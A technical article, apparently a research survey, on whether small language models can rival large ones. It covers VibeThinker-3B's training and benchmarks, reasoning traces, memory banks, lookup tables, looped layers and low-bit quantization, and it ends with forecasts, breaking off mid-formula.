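A small model can come very close to a large one on competition math. VibeThinker-3B, which researchers at the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo released in June 2026, has 3 billion parameters and matches models more than 200 times its size on one well-known contest. It trails the best of those models by a wide margin on harder programming problems and graduate-level science, and its developers didn't train it for long tasks with tools. It also reasons at length before it answers, so it saves much more memory than computation.

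### Why writing helps

A language model passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before it. VibeThinker-3B has 36 layers, according to Sebastian Raschka's *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*. It must therefore finish the whole calculation in 36 successive steps if it answers immediately. Writing reasoning tokens first lets it record an intermediate result, read it back and continue from there for another 36 steps, and each extra token also adds computation.

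Writing out intermediate steps helps even extremely small models. In *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Valle and Reid (2026) trained models with four layers and about a million parameters to find the path to the most deeply nested bracket in a string. Some models trained on answers alone, while others also saw a written trace that removed irrelevant brackets step by step. On a middle range of depths left out of training, models without the trace were right 80.5% of the time, and models with it 98%. When the researchers replaced the contents of the trace with dots, the score fell to 4%, so the benefit came from the intermediate results rather than the extra tokens.

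The tiny models didn't learn a fully general method, though. At greater depths than any in training, the trace raised the score only from 51% to 67%. At shallower depths, which need longer traces, it lowered the score from 40% to 22%.

Reasoning before answering can greatly improve the scores of models that people use. *Think Twice* (2026) reports that Praxis, a small model in the Metis-1.6 series, scored 51.8% on MATH-500 when it answered directly and 78.8% when it reasoned first. On harder problems from the February 2026 Harvard–MIT tournament (HMMT), its score rose from 0% to 22.7%.

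Reasoning doesn't help every small model on every task. In a test of 3D reasoning about images, *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found that reasoning raised the score of Qwen3.5-27B from 53.4 to 67.0. It made no clear difference to Google's phone-sized Gemma 4 E4B, which scored 56.0 without reasoning and 53.8 with it.

Snell, Lee and colleagues published *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* in 2024, shortly before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. They compared a small model that spent extra computation on each problem with a model about 14 times as large, keeping total computation equal. The small model could do better on problems it sometimes solved without the extra computation, but the larger model did better on the hardest problems.

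### Training on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning has a similar limitation. For each problem, the model writes several answers, and a program gives each one a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common method then compares each reward with the group's average:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

If two of eight answers are right, the average r̄ is 0.25, so the right answers get A = 0.75 and the wrong ones get A = −0.25. Many versions also divide by the spread of the rewards. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable. If all eight answers are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

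Problems that a model always solves are just as useless. To train VibeThinker-3B, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, therefore gave each problem a weight of

w = exp(−γD)

where γ is a positive constant and D measures how far the share of right answers is from one half. Problems near the edge of the model's ability count most. A small model solves fewer hard problems at the start, so it has fewer to learn from unless a teacher first shows it how to solve some.

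### How Weibo trained VibeThinker-3B

Xu and colleagues relied heavily on stronger models as teachers. They started with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a coding model from 2024, and collected problems with answers that a program could check. They rewrote these to make new problems, had the teachers solve each one several times, and took the majority answer as correct. They kept different solutions to the same problem so that the small model would learn more than one approach.

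They fine-tuned the model on all of this material, then on the hardest part of it, which contained only solutions of at least 5,000 tokens to problems that their earlier 1.5-billion-parameter model mostly failed to solve. They then used reinforcement learning on math, programming and science in turn. Finally, they trained one model on the best solutions from all three stages and used more reinforcement learning to make it better at following instructions.

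One stage taught the model to be briefer by rewarding shorter correct answers more than longer correct answers to the same problem. With two correct answers, the shorter got a reward of 1.2 and the longer 0.8. Cutting answers off early to save tokens damaged the model's long reasoning, and the model didn't fully recover when the researchers later raised the limit, so they eventually allowed 64,000 tokens from the start.

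Raschka points out that the report doesn't give the total computing time or test every stage separately. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the result came from reinforcement learning and how much from the teachers' solutions.

### How close it comes

The table shows some of the scores Xu and colleagues report. IMO-AnswerBench has 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and LiveCodeBench and OJBench are sets of programming problems.

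| Model | Total parameters | AIME 2026 | IMO-AnswerBench | LiveCodeBench v6 | OJBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 76.4 | 80.2 | 38.6 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 48.7 | 62.0 | 23.5 | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 90.2 | 61.9 | 61.0 | – | 71.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 78.3 | 80.8 | 48.4 | 82.4 |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 95.8 | 82.5 | 85.5 | 55.0 | 86.0 |
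| Gemini 3 Pro | Undisclosed | 91.7 | 83.1 | 87.4 | 58.8 | 91.9 |

The small model looks best on AIME, but AIME has only 30 problems, and the best models solve nearly all of them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists AIME scores of 97.1 to 99.2 for three open models with more than 500 billion parameters. Large open models in the same comparison score only 27 to 47 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, and 3 to 23 on CritPt, which tests research-level physics. These lower scores make it easier to tell models apart, but Xu and colleagues don't report a score on either test.

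The comparison is also uneven because Xu and colleagues ran their own model but mostly took the other scores from developers' reports and public leaderboards. For example, they list Phi-4 Reasoning Plus at 81.9 on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch AI lists it at 68.9. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of VibeThinker-3B's scores.

The best evidence against memorization comes from LeetCode, a website that holds regular programming contests. Xu and colleagues gave the model 32 problems from contests held between late April and the end of May 2026, with four attempts at each. It passed the hidden tests on 123 of 128 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex passed all 128, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 passed 111, and GLM-5 passed 98. The problems were weeks old, so the model is unlikely to have trained on them. But 32 problems is a small sample, and the other models may have run with different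 settings.

### Are reasoning and knowledge separate?

Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning and storing knowledge are "only partially coupled". On their account, a model reasons by reusing a small number of procedures, such as searching for an approach and correcting mistakes, and these fit into few parameters. Knowledge needs many more because each fact must be stored separately. As evidence, they cite the model's weaker score on GPQA Diamond, which requires scientific knowledge.

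This fits the record of open models since 2023, which have improved much faster on reasoning tests than at recalling obscure facts, but it doesn't easily explain two results in the table. VibeThinker-3B trails GLM-5 by 16.4 points on OJBench, slightly more than the 15.8 points on GPQA Diamond. OJBench consists of programming problems with checkable answers, where a small reasoning model ought to do well.

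Qwen3.5-4B scores 6 points higher than VibeThinker-3B on GPQA Diamond with only about a third more parameters, so size can't explain the whole shortfall. VibeThinker-3B started from an older model that specialized in code, and it may have been trained on less scientific text.

Xu and colleagues also tested what happens when the model spends far more computation on each problem. It writes 32 answers, picks out five key claims from each and tries to refute them. Each answer then gets a weight of

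(claims that survive / 5)⁵

so one failed claim cuts the weight from 1 to 0.33, and two cut it to 0.08. The final answer with the largest total weight wins. This removed 57% of the errors on HMMT 2025 but only 9% on GPQA Diamond, as one would expect if the model lacked the facts. However, it removed only 18% on IMO-AnswerBench, where facts should matter less. Extra attempts can't help much when nearly all of them fail in the same way, whether the cause is a missing fact or a method that the model hasn't learned.

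### Learning to reason with 13 parameters

Another result seems to suggest that reasoning needs very few parameters. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, to 91% by training 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes. The model itself has 7.6 billion parameters, which the researchers round to 8 billion.

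Their method leaves the original parameters alone and adds a small correction to each table of parameters W:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vₖPₖ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from W and describe its strongest patterns. The P's are fixed random tables. Only the numbers v₁ to vₖ change during training, and many layers can share them. The correction can therefore strengthen, weaken or mix patterns the model already has, but it has almost no room to store anything new.

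The size of the gain is unclear. The paper's text puts the untrained model's score at 76%, which makes the gain 15 points. A table in the same paper, with baselines from another team, shows a rise from 88.2% to 91.8% with training, less than 4 points. The gains on harder tests are clearer. Training 13 parameters raised the score from 64.6 to 74.6 on MATH-500 and from 3.3 to 16.0 on AIME 2024. The average across six tests rose by 9.8 points, about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion parameters.

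The result shows that a 26-byte change can bring out a model's ability to reason, though the model still needs all its other parameters to solve a problem. Morris and colleagues theorize that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, perhaps by writing longer answers. That seems by far the most likely explanation, since 26 bytes can't hold much mathematics.

Some of what training brought out may have been memorized. Morris and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and researchers have found signs that Qwen2.5 models saw public math problems in pretraining. Meta's Llama 3 gained much less from training. It barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters and reached only 85% on GSM8K with about 500.

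The training method also mattered. With 13 parameters, reinforcement learning reached 91% on GSM8K, while fine-tuning on written solutions reached 83%. Fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to do as well. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model learning from written solutions must absorb all their details, useful or not, while a reward provides only one bit of information, whether the answer was right.

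Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get most of the benefit. With 16 trained parameters, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 got less than a third of the gain from full training. If reinforcement learning mainly brings out what a model learned in pretraining, it has less to bring out in a smaller model. VibeThinker-3B suggests that developers can make up for some of this by first training the model on many worked solutions, which requires training far more than 13 parameters.

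### What might hold small models back

#### Too few layers

Small models usually have fewer layers, so they can do less computation for each token. They can get around this by writing out the steps of a calculation whenever they can break it down, although a shallower model may need more steps. Writing may help less with skills that are hard to spell out, such as seeing early which approach to a proof is worth trying.

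*Position* (Singh, Bastos and Mulang', 2026) argues formally that small models have fixed limits. It proves that a small model with access to a database and a conventional program can do tasks that it can't do alone. But the part of the proof about computation assumes that such tasks exist, and it doesn't give a model size at which the limit applies. It also concerns models that learned only from a teacher's final answers, so it doesn't cover models that reason in writing.

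#### Errors that add up

A more practical problem is that mistakes accumulate over long tasks. If a model makes an uncorrected mistake at each step with probability e, its chance of getting through n steps is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If errors are independent, a model that makes an error on 1% of steps has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without one, and a less than 1% chance of completing 500. With an error rate of 0.1%, the chances are 90% and 61%. Two models that perform almost equally well on short problems can therefore differ greatly on long ones.

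The formula assumes that errors are independent and that one mistake ruins the task, but models catch some of their mistakes. If a model corrects a share c of them, e becomes e(1 − c), so a model that errs 1% of the time and catches nine mistakes in ten does as well as one that errs 0.1% of the time and catches none. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), which mostly tested models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, found that reasoning models recovered 2.3 to 2.7 times as often as ordinary ones on tests that depend heavily on reasoning. Models this size can learn to correct themselves, though probably not often enough for tasks with hundreds of steps.

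#### Agent tasks

In agent tasks, a model uses tools over many steps, for example to read files, change code and run tests. Mistakes are harder to undo than in a math problem, because a wrong edit can break something the model won't look at again until much later.

Users of coding agents often report from experience that models below about 27 billion parameters do badly. A proper test of that threshold would compare models of several sizes with the same training and tools.

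The measured results are consistent with a size threshold below 27 billion parameters, but they don't show where it is. Artificial Analysis reports that phone-sized models score near zero on long agent tasks, while Qwen3.6-27B's developer reports that it slightly outscored a far larger model at fixing real software bugs. Training also matters a great deal, since Qwen3.6-27B did much better on command-line tasks than its predecessor of the same size. If developers can get similar gains from smaller models, the threshold will fall.

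VibeThinker-3B's results don't settle whether a small model can reason as well as a large one. Its developers didn't train it to use tools, and they advise against using it in coding agents, according to the model card reproduced in Hugging Face's *VibeThinker 3B MLX*. Its LeetCode results are therefore a poor guide to everyday programming. Contest problems are short and self-contained, while a real bug may involve dozens of files that someone else wrote.

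### The case for specialists

A small model that specializes in a narrow area can beat a much larger general model. VibeThinker-3B did so on several math and programming tests, and a 0.6-billion-parameter student model beat its much larger teacher on logic puzzles.

Both examples are tasks where a program can check the answer. This makes training cheap, because a developer can keep generating problems without needing a person to grade the results. Building such a specialist model for legal advice or for editing prose is much harder.

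Singh and colleagues propose that companies use specialized small models only to pull names, dates and requests out of documents, while ordinary software looks up the facts and applies the rules. The small model then needs neither much knowledge nor long reasoning. This suits work with fixed rules, such as checking invoices, but someone has to write the rules first.

Specialist models could also share a base model. The update that Morris and colleagues trained is so small that a phone could store thousands like it and switch between them. But such small updates work best on large models, and they can't add facts that the base model lacks.

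### What the extra tokens cost

By the usual rule, the arithmetic for an answer is 2 operations per active parameter per token. The cost of a small model relative to a large one is then

(N_S / N_L) × (T_S / T_L)

where N is the number of active parameters, T the number of tokens in the answer, and S and L stand for small and large. A model one tenth the size that writes 20 times as many tokens does 1/10 × 20, or twice, the arithmetic. It comes out ahead only if it writes less than ten times as much.

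The rule underestimates the computation used by small models that write long answers, because it leaves out attention, the step that relates each new token to the earlier ones. Based on the dimensions Raschka lists for VibeThinker-3B, attention takes about 300,000 operations per earlier token each time the model produces a new one. After about 21,000 tokens, attention takes as much arithmetic per new token as the parameters do. Over an answer of 64,000 tokens, the true total is about two and a half times the rule's estimate. The rule also underestimates the computation for larger models, but attention is usually a smaller share of their total.

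Long answers use memory as well. For a model with the same dimensions, the KV cache for 64,000 tokens takes about 2.4 GB at 16 bits, more than the 1.5 GB that 3 billion parameters take at 4 bits. Long answers are also slow. Another 3-billion-parameter model ran at 14 tokens per second on an iPhone 17 Pro. At that speed, a 5,000-token answer takes six minutes and a 64,000-token answer takes more than an hour.

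A small model can lose its advantage in computation by making many attempts. VibeThinker-3B scores 97.1 on AIME 2026 when it writes 32 answers to each problem. *Beam Model Technical Report* lists the same score for Inkling, which uses 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters for each token. If all the answers are equally long, VibeThinker-3B does 2.3 times as much arithmetic as Inkling does for a single answer, even before checking its claims. But it has less than 1/300 as many parameters to store.

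The trade still makes sense for someone whose device can't hold the larger model, or who can't send private data to a company that runs one. A student who wants help with a geometry problem on a plane may be happy to wait ten minutes.

A small model can also save computation when most problems are easy and a program can check the answers, because a developer can try the small model first and pass only its failures to the large one. If the small model uses a fifth as much computation per answer and solves 80% of the problems, the average is 0.2 + 0.2 × 1, or 40% of what the large model would use alone. If the small model writes so much that each answer takes twice as much computation as the large model's, this arrangement uses more computation than the large model alone, however many problems the small model solves.

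## Can new architectures, outside memory and lower-precision weights raise the limits?

New designs can make the models that run on a phone or laptop more capable, but none has yet been shown to fit more facts into each parameter. Some keep facts in cheaper storage, outside the fast memory that a processor reads for every token. Others run the same layers several times or store each parameter in fewer bits. Each of these designs needs more storage or computation, or loses some accuracy.

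### Looking facts up in documents

The simplest remedy for a model's poor recall is to give it relevant text. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the model's context. RETRO, a 2022 design by Borgeaud and colleagues, let a language model draw on a large bank of raw text as it made predictions. The owner of such a bank can update it without retraining the model.

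Retrieval helps most with the facts that small models don't retain. Li cites work in which it succeeded on little-known subjects where models' own memory failed. But the gain depends heavily on the documents. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025), Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple tested retrieval on small models that had only been pretrained. Wikipedia passages raised a 1.4-billion-parameter model's average on seven tests of specific knowledge from 46.9 to 49.2, but passages from the model's own training data, a 70-terabyte web collection, lowered it to 46.1. Reading the passages also multiplied computation by 1.7 for Wikipedia and 2.3 for the web text. A model trained to follow instructions, with a better search system, would probably gain more.

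A model that uses retrieval must still work out what to look up. If someone asks when a bridge opened, the question contains the search terms. But if someone asks for breakfast ideas and mentions that they take a statin, the model needs to look up which foods interact with the drug. Grapefruit can make some statins dangerous, and a model that hasn't learned that foods and drugs interact is unlikely to search for this. The same difficulty arises in mathematics, where the theorem needed to solve a problem may share no words with it.

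Questions that require several searches are also awkward. To find the birthplace of a bridge's designer, a system must first find the designer's name. A small model that reasons well can plan such searches, but each one takes time and adds text to the context. A small model therefore still needs basic knowledge of many subjects in its parameters, even if it looks up the details.

### Loading facts only when a question needs them

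Pouransari and colleagues' design keeps facts in parameters but leaves most of those parameters in storage. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents by topic into 16 groups, split each group into 16 smaller ones, and repeated this until they had four levels, with 65,536 groups at the bottom. A group can have its own block of parameters. For each question, a program finds the closest group at each level and adds those groups' blocks to the model's layers.

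A block changes only when the model trains on a document from that block's group. Text about football therefore can't overwrite what a block has learned about chemistry, which helps the model keep rare facts.

If a block at level l has s_l parameters, the sizes are

loaded for a question = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄

whole bank = 16s₁ + 16²s₂ + 16³s₃ + 16⁴s₄

For their smallest model, the researchers used only the top three levels, with block sizes in the ratio 16 to 4 to 1. The bank was then 256 times as large as the part the model loaded.

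The table shows average scores on the tests of specific knowledge. As a control, the researchers trained one extra block of the same size and used it for every question. This separates the benefit of choosing the right block from the benefit of more parameters and training.

| Model | Parameters loaded | Parameters in the bank | No memory | Control | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 18 million | 4.6 billion | 34.1 | 35.7 | 40.3 |
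| 410 million | 50 million | 12.7 billion | 40.9 | 41.8 | 45.9 |
| 1.4 billion | 153 million | 21.1 billion | 49.7 | 51.3 | 54.9 |

The gain over the control shrank from 4.6 points to 3.6 as the models grew, so a 4-billion-parameter phone model might gain less. The models improved most on rare facts. The largest model's accuracy on the atomic numbers of the elements that appear least often in the training text rose from 17% to 83%.

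Learned memory also beat retrieval in a test where both used the same method to find relevant material. The 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 52.4 with learned memory and 49.2 with Wikipedia passages, and the memory added only about 10% to the computation. Using both can work better than using either alone. The 410-million-parameter model scored 44.5 with memory, 41.6 with Wikipedia and 45.7 with both.

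The memory bank uses parameters very inefficiently, though. With it, the 160-million-parameter model scored about the same as the ordinary 410-million-parameter one, but needed almost 12 times as many parameters in total. The design makes sense only because devices have far more storage than fast memory. Even so, the banks took up 9 to 42 GB, which is a lot of a phone's storage for one app.

Developers can add a memory bank to a model that has already been trained. Doing so raised Llama 3.2 1B's score by 3.9 points on tests of specific knowledge but lowered it by 1.3 on tests of common knowledge, perhaps because the researchers' training text was worse than Meta's. On a server graphics card, finding and loading the memory blocks and running the larger model added about 5% to the time for a 40-token answer. Pouransari and colleagues estimated but did not measure loading times for a device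 with slower storage.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model also uses a fraction of its parameters at a time, but its router chooses experts based on the results of earlier layers. The device can't determine in advance which experts it will need, so it has to keep all of them in fast memory.

In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They trained a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model, each with 3.8 billion active parameters, on the same 262 billion tokens. They also trained two versions with a lookup table called Engram. The scores are in percent.

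| Test | Dense (4.1 billion in total) | Mixture of experts (26.7 billion) | With table (26.7 billion) | With larger table (39.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | 33.0 | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (facts) | 15.1 | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MMLU (academic exams) | 48.6 | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (logic puzzles) | 42.8 | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| MATH (competition math) | 15.2 | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

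For about the same computation, the mixture-of-experts model did much better than the dense one on every test. But it has 6.5 times as many parameters, which at 4 bits each would take up 13.4 GB, compared with 2.1 GB for the dense model. Cheng and colleagues didn't train a dense model with 27 billion parameters, which would probably have done even better but needed about seven times the computation.

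Recall in mixture-of-experts models depends mostly on total size. On Li's questions about obscure facts, total parameter count accounted for 67% of the variation in these models' scores, while active parameter count accounted for only 41%. A model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, should therefore recall far more facts than a dense 3-billion-parameter model, but it is too large to fit on the same phone.

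Adding experts may improve reasoning less than memorization. A 2024 study by Jelassi and colleagues, cited by Pouransari and colleagues, found that adding experts kept improving memorization, but reasoning leveled off if the number of active parameters stayed the same. Cheng and colleagues' results show a less clear split, since the MATH score nearly doubled. However, they tested only one number of experts on MATH, so their model may have had too few for reasoning to level off.

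Mixtures of experts can still be useful on phones when speed matters more than memory. LFM2.5-8B-A1B, which leads Artificial Analysis's one-minute test, is a mixture of experts with about 8 billion parameters.

### A table the device can read ahead of time

Engram avoids the router's main drawback by using the text itself to determine which entries to look up. At each token, a fixed formula turns the last two tokens, and separately the last three, into positions in a large table of learned numbers. The device can compute these positions as soon as it has the text, so it can fetch the entries from slower memory while the first layer is still running.

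The same few words can mean different things, and unrelated phrases sometimes share a position in the table. The model therefore multiplies what it finds by

α = σ(h · k / √d)

where h is the model's current internal state for the token, k is computed from the table entry, and d is the number of values in each. Both are rescaled first. σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. If the entry doesn't fit the context, α is close to 0 and the model mostly ignores it.

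Cheng and colleagues made room for the first table by cutting the number of selectable experts from 72 to 55, keeping the total size the same. The swap raised the score on logic puzzles by 5 points, but the PopQA score by only 0.2. The table doesn't seem to hold many more facts than the experts it replaced. Its main benefit is probably that the early layers no longer have to work out what a familiar phrase refers to. In an example from earlier work, an ordinary model took six layers to recognize "Diana, Princess of Wales". With Engram, the results at layer 5 most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without it.

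The model stores many of its facts in the table. When the researchers switched the table off, scores on factual tests fell to between 29 and 44% of their former level, while reading comprehension scores stayed at 81 to 93%. The drop probably overstates the table's share of the facts, because the model was never trained to work without it.

A lookup table can't completely replace the experts, because it only stores information for retrieval. In smaller experiments, the best results came from giving the table 20 to 25% of the parameters that are inactive for any one token.

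The strongest argument for Engram on consumer devices is how little it slows a model. Cheng and colleagues put a 100-billion-parameter table in a server's ordinary memory rather than on its graphics card. This slowed a 4-billion-parameter model by 1.9% and an 8-billion-parameter model by 2.8%. A gaming PC also has separate ordinary memory, though rarely enough for a table that size. On a phone, a large table would have to sit in flash storage, which is slower. The researchers propose keeping rarely used entries on a solid-state drive, but they didn't test this.

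### Running the same layers several times

A developer short of memory can also have the model use each parameter more than once per token. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces two models that do this, called Ouro, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. The smaller one has 24 layers and passes each token through all of them four times, for 96 successive steps. This gives the model more computation per token without requiring it to generate extra text.

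Easy tokens need fewer passes. After each pass t, a small extra component estimates a probability λ_t that the model should stop. The chance that it should have stopped by pass n is

1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₙ)

and the model stops once this exceeds a threshold chosen by the user. With an average of 2.5 passes, the smaller model scored about 66% on MMLU, compared with 67% for all four. More than four passes made it slightly worse, since it had trained with four for most of its pretraining.

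#### Skills and facts

Looping didn't increase storage. Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with invented biographies on models of 1 to 40 million parameters, and both looped and ordinary models stored about 2 bits per parameter.

Running a small model's layers more than once can make it much better at arithmetic. Researchers trained tiny models to work out nested expressions without writing any steps. On expressions with 24 operations, a three-layer model was right 11% of the time with one pass through its layers and 92% with four. A model with 12 separate layers, which does the same amount of computation as the four passes, was right only 35% of the time, perhaps because it had to learn the same procedure again in different layers.

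Ouro's own scores show a similar difference between skills and facts, though less clearly. Going from one pass to four raised the smaller model's score on MMLU's elementary mathematics questions from 31% to 79%, but on "global facts" only from 36% to 39%. However, its geography score rose from 44% to 82%, and geography also requires many facts. The one-pass scores are a poor baseline because Ouro learned to spread its computation over several passes.

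#### How much looping gains

Before any reasoning training, the smaller Ouro model scored 82.4 on MATH-500, compared with 59.6 for an ordinary model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, but Qwen3 led on MMLU, 73.2 to 67.4. The two models were trained on different text, and the last stage of Ouro's pretraining included many questions with worked answers, so its whole lead in math can't be attributed to looping.

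The researchers' smaller controlled tests are more informative. They compared looped models, which run the same layers several times, with ordinary models that run the same total number of layers once each. The ordinary models always did better. With four passes, the gap was 3.9 points for the smallest models in the published comparison and 2.5 for those with about 1.3 billion parameters. On a phone, losing 2.5 points is a good trade for storing only about a quarter of the layers. But at the two largest sizes, the looped models didn't improve steadily with more passes. All these models trained on only 20 billion tokens, so the result could change with longer training.

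#### What looping costs

With four passes, the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro does more arithmetic per token than an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model. Each pass produces its own intermediate results, and storing them all would make the KV cache four times as large. The researchers found that the model could discard the results of the first three passes while generating an answer, though this lowered its MATH-500 score by 2 points. It still had to keep the results of all four passes for the user's prompt.

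Looped models are also harder to train. Zhu and colleagues started with eight passes but cut them to four because training became unstable. They then tried reinforcement learning, which brought no significant gain. They suspect the models had little left to gain after extensive fine-tuning, and the software for generating answers quickly didn't support a varying number of passes. Reinforcement learning has been important for small reasoning models, so this is a serious drawback if later teams can't fix it.

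### Storing each parameter in fewer bits

In July 2026, PrismML released Bonsai 27B, a compressed version of Qwen3.6-27B. In the smallest version, every parameter is either −1 or +1, and each group of parameters shares a 16-bit number that sets its scale. With 128 parameters in a group, the average is

1 + 16/128 = 1.125 bits

which is the figure given on the web page *Bonsai 27B*. At that rate, 27 billion parameters take 3.8 GB, close to the 3.9 GB that PrismML states. A larger version also allows 0. Three possible values take log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, which brings the average to 1.71 bits and the size to about 5.9 GB. The files people can actually download are bigger, at 7.2 or 8.5 GB, according to The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model*.

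#### How much ability survives

PrismML tested the models on 15 benchmarks. The original averaged 85.0, the larger compressed version 80.5 and the smallest 76.1. The smallest kept 90% of the original's score, but it gave wrong answers 24% of the time, up from 15% for the original. Math and coding scores barely fell, while scores for image understanding, following instructions and using tools fell most. Those losses matter because PrismML promotes the model for agents that run on a phone.

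The method seems better than ordinary rounding. Bonsai, at 3.9 GB, scored higher than a conventional 9.4 GB version of the same model, which scored 72.7.

All these scores come from the company. One outside page, Hugging Face's *Bonsai-27B for hipfire (.hfq)*, lists the repackaged models' perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text where lower is better. It is 17.76 for the smallest version and 16.69 for the larger one. That fits PrismML's ranking of the two, but is little evidence of how well either one solves problems.

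PrismML's published charts compare Bonsai with other versions of the same 27-billion-parameter model. A more useful comparison for a phone owner would be with a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, which takes up about the same space. Comparing them fairly would require running both on the same tests under the same limits.

#### The limit set by the file

File size puts a hard limit on how many facts a compressed model can store. At 2 bits of fact per parameter, the best case in the laboratory, a model with 27 billion parameters would hold 54 billion bits, or 6.75 GB. If the original model were full of unrelated facts, compressing it into a 3.9 GB file would lose at least 42% of them. The loss would be larger in practice, because the file also has to hold grammar and reasoning skills.

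Released models probably store far fewer facts than they could. If Qwen3.6-27B stores half a bit of factual information per parameter, its facts take up only 1.7 GB, and all of them could in principle survive a move to lower-precision weights. But not every bit in a model's file stores facts. Allen-Zhu and Li's models kept 2 bits of factual information per parameter at 8-bit precision, but only 0.7 at 4-bit.

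Those results suggest that, if facts are the priority, 3.9 GB is better used for 8-bit weights than for 4-bit ones. A model with 3.9 billion parameters at 8 bits would hold about 0.98 GB of facts, while one with 7.8 billion at 4 bits would hold 0.68 GB. To match the 8-bit model, Bonsai would need to keep 0.29 bits of facts per parameter. It might, since PrismML's method is much better than ordinary rounding, but long pretraining may make a model more fragile when compressed.

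An average over 15 tests can't settle this, especially when many of them measure math, coding or tool use. Asking both versions the same obscure questions would test it directly.

### Is memory a better measure of "small"?

A model's size in gigabytes is a better guide than its parameter count to whether a device can run it. The table shows roughly how much memory several models need, assuming 4 bits per parameter for all except Bonsai and excluding the KV cache.

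| Model | Parameters stored (billions) | Parameters used per token (billions) | Fast memory | Slower storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues' dense model | 4.1 | 3.8 | 2.1 GB | – |
| Their mixture of experts | 26.7 | 3.8 | 13.4 GB | – |
| The same size with an Engram table | 26.7 | 3.8 | 10.5 GB | 2.9 GB |
| Pouransari and colleagues' largest model | 22.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 GB | 10.6 GB |
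| Ouro 1.4B with four passes | 1.4 | about 5, counting repeats | 0.7 GB | – |
| Bonsai 27B, smallest version | 27 | 27 | 3.9 GB | – |

Four of these models have 22 to 27 billion parameters but need from 0.8 to 13.4 GB of fast memory. A model's size in gigabytes also sets an upper limit on how many facts it can hold, however many parameters its developer fits into that space.

But dividing a score by gigabytes is a bad way to rank models. PrismML does this with a measure it calls intelligence density, on which the smallest Bonsai scores 0.530 and the larger version 0.400. Both figures match

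log₂(1 / share of wrong answers) / size in GB

On this measure, a 0.1 GB model that got only 20% of answers right would score 3.2, six times Bonsai's score, despite being useless. A better comparison fixes a memory limit and tests which model does best within it, as Artificial Analysis does with its 8 GB limit for phones.

A model that fits on a phone may still be too slow to use. The Decoder reports that the smallest Bonsai generates about 11 tokens per second on an iPhone 17 Pro Max and about 672 tokens for each percentage point of battery charge. At those rates, a 20,000-token answer would take about half an hour and use about 30% of the battery.

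## What do forecasters expect, and what do their forecasts depend on?

Most forecasters expect small models to keep improving, and several predictions for specific dates would require little more than continued progress on academic tests at the recent pace. It is much less clear that small models will catch up with larger ones on long tasks or hold many more facts. The forecasts also depend on conditions outside the laboratory, such as the price of memory chips and companies' willingness to release models for free.

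### Investment, then AI researchers

Xiao and colleagues expect the Densing Law to hold "for a considerable period". They argue that better models benefit many industries, so companies invest more in research, which raises capability density. If AI systems eventually learn to do research on their own, density could grow even faster. Researchers will have to keep replacing the tests used to measure density, because models will soon do well on the current ones.

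They give no end date, but the law can't hold for long at a fixed score. Halving the number of parameters needed for that score every 3.5 months would shrink a model about 145,000-fold in five years. By April 2030, a model with fewer than 500,000 parameters would match a 70-billion-parameter model from April 2025. That is about half the size of the tiny models that Valle and Reid trained on strings of brackets.

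The same paper gives a reason to doubt the economic argument. If a model half the size can match any new model within about three months, developers have little time to earn back what they spent on training. Xiao and colleagues advise them to look for more efficient training methods instead of simply adding text. Investors might spend less, which would slow the trend.

### Diminishing returns to scale

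Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that cheap models will catch up because extra training compute brings less and less improvement. They start with a formula for the loss of a model whose developer divides the compute well between size and text:

L = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

A "meek" developer always spends $1,000 on training, which at first buys about 10²⁰ operations. Each year, better hardware provides 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. Together these increase the developer's effective compute 3.9-fold a year. A frontier company benefits from the same progress and also raises its spending 3.6-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. If both start with $1,000, the gap between their losses after t years is

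ΔL = 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

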